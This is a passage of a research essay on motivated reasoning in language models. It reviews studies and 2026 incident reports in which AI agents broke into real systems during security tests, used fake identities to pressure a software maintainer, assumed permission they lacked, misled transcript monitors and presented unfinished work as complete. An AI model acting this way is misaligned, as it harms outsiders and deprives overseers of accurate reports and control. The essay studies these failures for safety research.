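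The rules did little to limit the models' behavior. They slowed learning, but a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly. Kunda's theory implies that people give up a conclusion when they can't make a respectable case for it, but these models kept their conclusions even when their arguments were very poor. This fits the suggestion that a grader, rather than an imagined observer, determines how good a model's excuses must be. The grader here rewarded helpful answers, so bad excuses didn't reduce the reward.

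### An instruction to make money

One sentence in a prompt can also slant a model's judgement, without further training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from someone at the company. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for telling the board.

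In some of the 3,600 runs, the prompt added that the model's primary objective was to maximize profit. It also warned against missing real risks. The added text raised the share of judgements that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points, and reduced recommendations to tell the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of runs, but the share that gave a financial reason for dismissing it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share that gave a financial reason for taking it seriously fell from 56.0% to 46.1%.

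When the warning sign was unmistakable, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it whatever its objective, as the prediction about justification implies. The result is much like that of the experiment with blurry stripes, where people's fear of a shock had more effect when the pattern was hard to see.

It is less clear that the models were doing anything wrong, since a manager who tells an assistant to put profit first might expect fewer borderline reports. In reply, So argues that if the models had only been following instructions, an instruction to put safety first should have made them more cautious. In a further experiment on four of the models, it did not.

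| Objective in the prompt | Change in judgements that accepted the reassurance |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 points |
| Profit and safety together | +6.4 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

The table gives some support to both sides. The models may already have treated safety as part of the job, in which case telling them so would add nothing. "Sound business judgement" had nearly as much effect as profit, although it names no outcome to aim for. The phrase may simply have prompted the models to write as managers do. The effect also varied widely, from more than 20 points in OpenAI's o4-mini to almost nothing in three of the eight models.

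### Marking one's own work

The prediction about fairness is that a model will read evidence properly when it has no stake in the result. Researchers could test this by showing a model the same piece of work twice, once labeled as its own and once as another model's.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. The tasks included writing code and judging how harmful a story was. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ratings of labelled work with ratings of the same work without a label. All ten models scored work higher when the label named them than when it named another model. Six both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

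A label naming the model that wrote a piece can be informative, because some models write better than others, but ten rival models can't all be the best. The label also seemed to matter more than who had really written the work. After the study excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, the rest showed no sign of giving higher overall scores to work they had actually written.

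These results support the prediction and suggest that an experimenter can give a model a stake, or remove it, by changing a line of text. They don't show where the stake comes from. Nobody in these experiments had rewarded the models for defending their work, and the models may have learned to do so from their training text, in which people often defend their own work. A fuller test would first train a drive into the model and then compare how it judges its own work with how it judges a stranger's.

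### Motive or role-play

Psychologists treat identity as one of the most important stakes in people's reasoning, and a prompt can give a model an identity. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, assigned political and social identities to eight models. Models with an identity were up to 9% worse at distinguishing true headlines from false ones than the same models without one. Models with a political identity were also up to 90% more likely to read data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their side. For example, a 90% increase would take a model from being right 40% of the time about unwelcome data to 76% of the time about welcome data. Prompts that asked the models to avoid bias mostly didn't help.

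The figures are the largest effects in the study, so the typical ones are smaller. A more basic problem is that telling a model to be a partisan in effect tells it to make partisan mistakes. It can play this role without its own reasoning being distorted, just as an actor can play a flat-earther without believing the earth is flat. Even sincere partisans may disagree with others because they have different prior beliefs, which was the main objection to political experiments on people. The same objection applies here, because a model that portrays a conservative has to portray what conservatives already think as well as what they want.

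Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on models with no assigned identity. The team included James Druckman, who had raised the objection about prior beliefs, and Daniel Molden, who co-wrote *Motivated Thinking*. The models did not behave as the researchers expected people to. So the human pattern appears only when researchers prompt a model to play a human character, which is easier to explain as role-play than as a motive.

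The distinction between a role and a trained drive may matter less to someone who relies on the model's answers, because a model playing a partisan still gives partisan advice. But a role should disappear when the prompt changes, while a drive that training put into the weights should persist, as the tendencies in Howe and Carroll's copies did even when the prompt contained the opposite instruction.

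### Reasons the model leaves out

Some models write convincing reasons for an answer even when they have no plausible motive to prefer it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. If the answer to one is yes, the answer to the other must be no.

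When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always correctly answered no, on the grounds that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 63% of its attempts. It justified one of these answers by claiming that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer they were biased towards. The share of question pairs showing such a pattern ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length.

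The cause seems to be a leaning towards "yes" or "no" on certain kinds of question, although Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording could also change which facts a model recalls. Neither explanation involves anything much like a desire. A model that had only been pretrained also showed the pattern, so reward can't be its only source. This is rationalization without motivated reasoning, which is a reason not to infer a drive from a suspicious argument.

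Later work found that models also make decisions that affect people for reasons they don't state. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by changing one detail of an application at a time. Most effects were a few percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion, but rarely gave religion as a reason. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and a minor one for the other.

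Researchers can deliberately produce the same behaviour with rewards. *Do models say what they learn?*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research, describes training a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to assess loan applications. The researchers rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It learned to do so about 99.5% of the time, but never gave nationality as a reason. When a Canadian's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called this a minor concern, but it cited a high risk of default for an American with the same finances.

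That is a large slant towards what training rewarded. The researchers suggest that chat models may be biased from the start against openly using nationality as a reason, which could explain why this model gave financial reasons instead.

### Whether the written reasoning does anything

Without excuses, the woman playing Civilization would presumably go to bed. A model's excuses, however, may not help it score well at all, because training strengthens everything that accompanies a high score, whether or not it contributed.

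Suppose that early in its training the loan model approves about half of all applicants, and that it usually describes the deficit as small before approving someone and as worrying before rejecting someone. Rewarding it for approving Canadians then strengthens both the approvals and the remarks about small deficits. Later the model may learn to go straight from "Canadian" to "approve". The remarks would then no longer affect its decisions, but they would persist because the scoring doesn't penalize them.

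Two tests gave conflicting evidence about whether the loan model relied on its written reasoning. When the researchers kept the reasoning but changed the applicant's nationality, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was evidently using the text. But when they made it answer without writing any reasoning, it still usually gave the decision that training had rewarded, which suggests it did not need the text.

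A commenter on *Do models say what they learn?* offers an explanation that fits both results. The model decides from the nationality, writes a rationalization, and then takes its answer from the rationalization because that is convenient and has always worked. The nationality was never swapped halfway through in training. The commenter suggests letting the model continue to reason after the swap, to see whether it finds a reason to change its decision. If it did, it would look much more like the woman, who replaces an excuse when it stops working.

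Howe and Carroll think their tasks can also be done without written reasoning, so some of the strained justifications they counted may be by-products that did not drive the choices. The result would still be real, because training changed both what the copies chose and how they wrote about it. But refuting the justifications, or training the model not to write them, might then leave the choices unchanged.

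### Predicting a rationalization before it starts

If a model decides first and writes its reasons afterwards, some trace of the decision should exist before it writes anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for this trace in the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) of three small models.

The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. Mirtaheri and Belkin called the reasoning motivated if a model switched to the hinted answer. They excluded cases in which the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. They then trained probes (small statistical models) to predict from the models' activations which cases would be motivated.

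Probes applied before the model wrote anything achieved an AUC of 65–82%. This is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read all of the reasoning to decide whether a model that gave the hinted answer would have given it anyway. The early probes did about as well at this task, and probes that used the activations at the end of the reasoning did better.

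Another probe predicted which answer the hint had favoured. In an example with one of the models, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, not much better than chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer, without mentioning the hint.

This is the most direct evidence that some models are inclined towards a conclusion before they argue for it, but it doesn't show that they want the conclusion. A model may follow a hint because it is unsure of the answer, as a student might sensibly follow an expert's hint, and the early probes may have detected that uncertainty. Hints changed fewer answers in algebra than in common-sense questions. That would be expected if models follow hints when they have no firm answer, but it also fits the prediction that a slant has more effect where the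 rules for a good answer are loose. The early AUC of 65–82% also means that in many cases the outcome was still open or the probe couldn't detect it.

To separate the effect of a motive from the effect of a hint, someone could use these probes on Howe and Carroll's model copies. Training pushes those copies toward the rewarded answer, and nothing in the prompt points to it.

### More ability and more reasoning

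There is hardly any direct evidence for the prediction that more capable models will write better justifications. Testing it would require models of different ability with the same drive, and readers who rate the models' justifications without knowing which model wrote each one.

Several studies have instead tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias, with mixed results. In a small follow-up, So found that the effect of the profit objective on o4-mini dropped from about 20 percentage points to 3 when the model reasoned at greater length. Arcuschin and colleagues found a slight change in the other direction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when its reasoning was kept short, but sometimes invented reasons to say yes or no when it could reason for much longer. This resembles the shopkeeper who keeps making comparisons until one supports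 his claim.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matching models that did not reason before answering. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study tested general errors of judgement such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, rather than reasoning towards a favoured conclusion. The result is still a reason to doubt that more reasoning alone will correct a slant.

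### One desire or several

A person with a strong wish may make excuses that contradict one another, but the excuses all serve the same aim. If a model's answers served conflicting aims, "desire" would be a poor name for whatever produced them.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obvious good answer, so that a model couldn't give conflicting answers merely because it misunderstood or didn't care. Another model then sorted the 20 answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

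To turn the sorting into a number, the researchers calculated the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each position, and then raised *e* to the power of *H* to get an effective number of positions. This number is 1 if all 20 answers agree, about 1.2 if one differs from the other 19, and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Versions of GPT-4.1 given narrow extra training, for example on insecure code, had between 1.1 and 2.3 times as many positions. A model trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography often said it was Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

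Some of the contradictions involved excuses. When the researchers asked the model trained on insecure code about any unintended goals, it answered once that it always strove for maximum power, and another time that it wanted to make the world a better place, which sometimes required breaking the rules. Graham and colleagues suspect that the original model's tendency towards harmlessness persisted and blended with the new tendency, producing pleasant-sounding reasons for bad behaviour. If they are right, the excuse is a compromise between two habits rather than a means to a single aim.

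This weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't apply equally to every experiment. The incoherent models had learned by imitating examples, whereas Howe and Carroll, and Khursheed and colleagues, trained theirs with rewards. Howe and Carroll's copies also became quite consistent in what they chose, which is enough to count as a drive if a drive means a lasting tendency. Two of the most incoherent models had also lost some arithmetic ability, so part of their incoherence may be general damage.

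Narrow training may make models less coherent. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary material into the training of two politically slanted models, the models' coherence returned to normal. AI companies train their models on very broad mixtures of material, so a drive that arose by accident in one of those models could be steadier than the drives researchers create in a laboratory.

None of these experiments tests the prediction that a steady aim matters most for long plans, because every step has to serve the same end. Nearly all of them end with a single answer. The longest tasks were programming problems on which Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating directly, so a model that cheated was repeating what had earned it points and did not have to work out how to reach a further goal.

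## Observations of AI agents carrying out long tasks

AI agents often work on much longer tasks than those in these experiments, and each step leaves a record. In 2026, several agents attacked real computer systems during security tests, and investigators used the records to work out why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. In each, a Claude model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it to them, and during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours they broke into outsiders' systems.

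The drive in these cases was to complete the task people had assigned. Anthropic found no other goals, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The records are therefore weak evidence about whether models develop goals that nobody assigned. They are better evidence of how a strong drive to finish a task affects the way a model interprets evidence and rules, and of how much planning that drive can direct.

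Anthropic was judging its own models. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the same four cases. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Signs of a real internet

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided early on to plant harmful software where the fictional target would install it. Because the model was on the public internet, real companies' systems installed the software instead. Over a run of nearly 1,900 actions, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation in its chain of thought. It tended to take signs that they were real as proof of how good the simulation was. For example, when outside security firms' scanners examined its software, it treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

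In July, Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic's researchers then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, without the task history, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the task, the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions, described the results as simulated in 72%, and ignored the question in the other 27%. The copies had no stake in the answer, and one of the five predictions was that a model would read evidence fairly in that situation.

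Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. The copies were answering a direct question, and nobody had told them that there was no internet access. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should doubt the first signs of reality, as the cook doubts a thermometer that reads 300° in tap water. Suppose the instructions justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each sign of reality was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The model should still be 96% confident after one sign, but only about 2% confident after six independent signs.

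Mythos 5 encountered far more than six signs. They weren't independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in such a replica. Its prior belief can explain why it dismissed the early signs, but is a poor explanation for why it dismissed nearly all of them over hundreds of actions.

### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 was attacking because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to continue. Anthropic added stronger evidence that the internet was real and resampled the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it noted that its target might be real and wrote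 that it was "proceeding regardless". Belief in a simulation was therefore apparently not the model's reason for continuing at that point.

When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its main plan, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Unlike strong hints, the added line left the model very little room to argue, so the result fits the idea that people give up a conclusion when they can no longer make a respectable case for it.

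### A reminder that wore off

The researchers also inserted a message from the user reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how long before a harmful step the message appeared.

| Model turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other cases it studied closely. A long record of an agent attacking a target makes another attack a likely continuation, whether or not the model has anything like a wish. An earlier reminder may even make another attack more likely, because the record then shows the model receiving an instruction and carrying on anyway. The result also resembles the missed cues in experiments on goal shielding.

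The accumulated text also affected the model's stated beliefs. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, nearly 90% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the harmful software. Twice during the run, a summary replaced the history to save space. After the second summary, the figure jumped to about 40%, although the internet the model was using had not changed.

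Mythos 5 kept changing its methods, whereas momentum would only explain why a model repeats what it has been doing. It needed an account to publish its software, so it tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number, and briefly looked for money to pay for one. When the plain statement ruled out its main plan, it sometimes looked for another way to reach the same goal. Its goal changed less than its methods did, which is better evidence of a drive than repeated steps would be.

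This is also recruited planning, which the model sustained for hours and adapted when something got in the way. But this behavior gives only limited support to the prediction that a drive will organize long plans in unfamiliar settings, because security exercises call for this kind of persistence and the model had probably practised similar tasks in training.

### Whether the model knew

Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 knew all along that the internet was real, which would make its talk of a simulation a cover story. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

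It also contradicted itself under questioning. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it dismissed the figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

Nothing had happened between those two answers to make a simulation more likely. Anthropic concludes that at least one of them can't have been an honest report of the model's belief. The model may instead have had no settled belief and produced whichever answer suited the latest question.

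The researchers also looked for hidden doubts in the model's activations, using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Of 234 actions in which the chain of thought mentioned a simulation, 44 had a description indicating that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", which may only summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

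Two observations suggest that Mythos 5 wasn't knowingly dishonest. It never tried to conceal what it had done, and it stopped its main plan because of a plain statement that the internet was real. If it already knew this, it would have learned nothing new from the statement. The second observation isn't decisive, because someone relying on an excuse might also stop once the excuse became unusable.

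Motivated reasoning strengthened by momentum seems to be the best explanation, though the model may also have had some unstated doubts. The behavior does not amount to scheming without deliberate hiding from overseers.

An excuse can mislead a monitor even when the model giving it is sincere. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Howe and Carroll's small monitor had a similar weakness.

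### Stopping, assuming permission and trying to quit

An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 investigated more carefully whether the internet was real. After its practice target shut down, it spent a long time running tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs that the internet was real, while the model itself had counted only 31%. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was openly considering the question.

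The model went on to break into an outsider's system, then recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. That suggests its mistake was sincere, but it was partly luck that it stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

This is more worrying if a model that misses one chance to stop is likely to miss the next. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and an 82% chance within 300. If the reruns that miss the clue keep missing it, most of them might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time.

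This model also admitted its bias more readily than Mythos 5. In follow-up questions it always agreed that it had been at least partly biased, and in 28% of its answers it changed its position to say that the internet was real. When the researchers let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four turns in every rerun that started from the loss of its target.

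In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit without any such offer. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it used a command to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times and, unable to leave, broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic has studied this case less closely. Both models seem more like workers who think they can't go home until the job is done than like people in the grip of a craving.

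Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognized that it was real, and assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. In follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. When asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none for a real company's system.

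Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, and additional evidence of this made almost no difference to its behavior. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model accessed the site from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases it only read pages. A firmer note from the user cut the share to zero. The original instructions hadn't defined which systems were in scope, so the model had to decide for itself, and it chose a convenient answer. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. A wish to continue would explain this, but so would never having learned to ask.

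### The maintainer in the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered in July 2026 that agents in its security tests had acted against real people. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

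In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted a harmful change to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The institute attributes the behaviour to persistence with the task, made worse in some runs by faulty instructions that left the agent believing there was no legitimate solution. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still overstepped.

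Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The model certainly set out to deceive the maintainer and planned over many steps to do it. But the maintainer was its target, not its overseer, and security exercises can involve tricking fictional people. How dishonest the model was depends partly on whether it believed this maintainer was fictional.

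In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the change, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some reruns they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they asked it about the maintainer. With about four added facts, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16, it attacked every time when allowed to continue. When they also added a section that said not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

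This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one plain line ended the main plan. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output given to the model, while the UK researchers put their facts in a summary that also contained the earlier plan, and the model detected contradictions within that summary.

A model that says, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and then attacks may know about the harm but not care enough. Or it may consider the harm only when asked, and not while working. Across the models tested, the chain of thought mentioned harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, which suggests that inattention was common. If so, Mythos 5 would be more like the sober man who ordered cocktails without thinking about the consequences than the man who argued himself into drinking.

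When Mythos 5 did argue, its arguments were often bad. For example, it often inferred that the software project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Human programmers use such tools too, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If that were true, the attack would have been acceptable. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably towards completing the task.

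The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The investigators knew that the maintainer was real, and people tend to overlook bad arguments for a conclusion they know is true. A model that mostly argues for a simulation will also make most of its mistakes in that direction. A better test would include cases in which the maintainer really was simulated, and would use judges who didn't know which cases those were.

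The comparison between models is more reliable because every model was judged against the same list of faults. Mythos 5's arguments were worse than those of less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability can't explain their faults. This is also evidence against the prediction that more capable models will write better excuses, though the models differed in training as well as ability.

### What training rewarded

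Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's bias. An automatic classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of the model's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in the process. If excuses had reliably raised scores, they should have become more common. The most common excuse, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for some violation. In about 10%, the model explained away a failure, in one case by calling a failed test an unrelated glitch.

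In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 behaved recklessly or dishonestly and justified it by saying its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved operating websites or applications, and some of the tasks had no working solution. Mythos 5 was right that the surroundings were simulated. Many training tasks are, so a model could reasonably learn to expect a simulation whenever it is unsure, without wishing for one. It would be more troubling for a model to learn that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation.

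Training may also have done too little to discourage the bias. Anthropic had built some exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. This supports the idea that bias in a model's reasoning depends on what its training rewards, although the experiment compared only one pair of models and another AI did the scoring.

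### Newer models and tests they recognize

Anthropic and the UK researchers both built simulated tests based on the incidents. Anthropic's tests included security exercises that the model could solve only by going out of scope, and ordinary computing tasks that it could complete only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. The UK test had 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

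| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempted breakout (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of harmful code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The two newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better than Mythos 5 on every test. But the rates depend heavily on how a test works. Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of Anthropic's exercises, where an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and tried to deliver harmful code in only 1% of the UK ones.

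In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Because that conclusion was correct, it is poor evidence of bias, though treating it as permission to do harm may still be a fault.

The improvement could also be smaller than it looks. In the UK scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, whereas the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

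When Opus 5 did not complete an attack, the reasons in its chain of thought were mostly that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5's reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. Such obstacles would no longer protect people once a more capable model could get around them.

### Work that looks finished

In ordinary use, agents often stop too soon instead of going too far. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects, the models tended to skip the hardest parts of large, loosely defined jobs, then present the work as complete, with long lists of what they had done. Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts of a small research project without mentioning it. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, an agent might call it future work or cite a nonexistent time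 limit. Yet when Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't.

Greenblatt had not seen these models lie in a clearly intentional way. He diagnoses "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning. He also suggests, more broadly, that the models seek apparent success: they try to look as if they have done well. He sees this as a jumble of habits that scored well in training, where graders could not easily check difficult work, rather than as one coherent aim.

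Suppose a grader gives a report 10 points if it has no visible failures, 6 if it discloses a failed part, and 4 if the grader notices an omission. A model that attempts a hard part, succeeds 30% of the time and discloses its failures will average 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6, or 7.2 points. If it skips that part without saying so and the grader misses the omission 80% of the time, it will average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8 points. Training on these scores would favour silent omissions, even if nobody wanted them.

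The same tendency could help explain the security cases. A confident report can't replace a flag, so a model driven to look successful has to find one, and may keep going for hours. On a vague research project, it can look successful much sooner. Greenblatt was writing about earlier models, but Mythos 5 also showed signs of both patterns in training. In about 19% of its flagged episodes it invented an excuse to give up, and in about 13% it looked for a loophole that would let it continue.

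Greenblatt was pushing agents to their limits, and he says it is often unclear whether a failure reflects bad motives or a lack of ability. For example, Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of room for text, which might be a learned precaution against being cut off. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist where even experts find the work hard to check.

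Greenblatt also noticed that agents which start their own AI reviewers sometimes give those reviewers instructions that lead to softer reviews. This resembles the warehouse example, in which the model arranges for a lenient inspector. He tentatively attributes it to a general habit of playing down problems, which would slant the instructions without any plan. A researcher could test this by requiring the agent to give its reviewers strict instructions. An agent with only the habit would accept the harsh review, whereas one that was planning for a good review would look for another way to get it.
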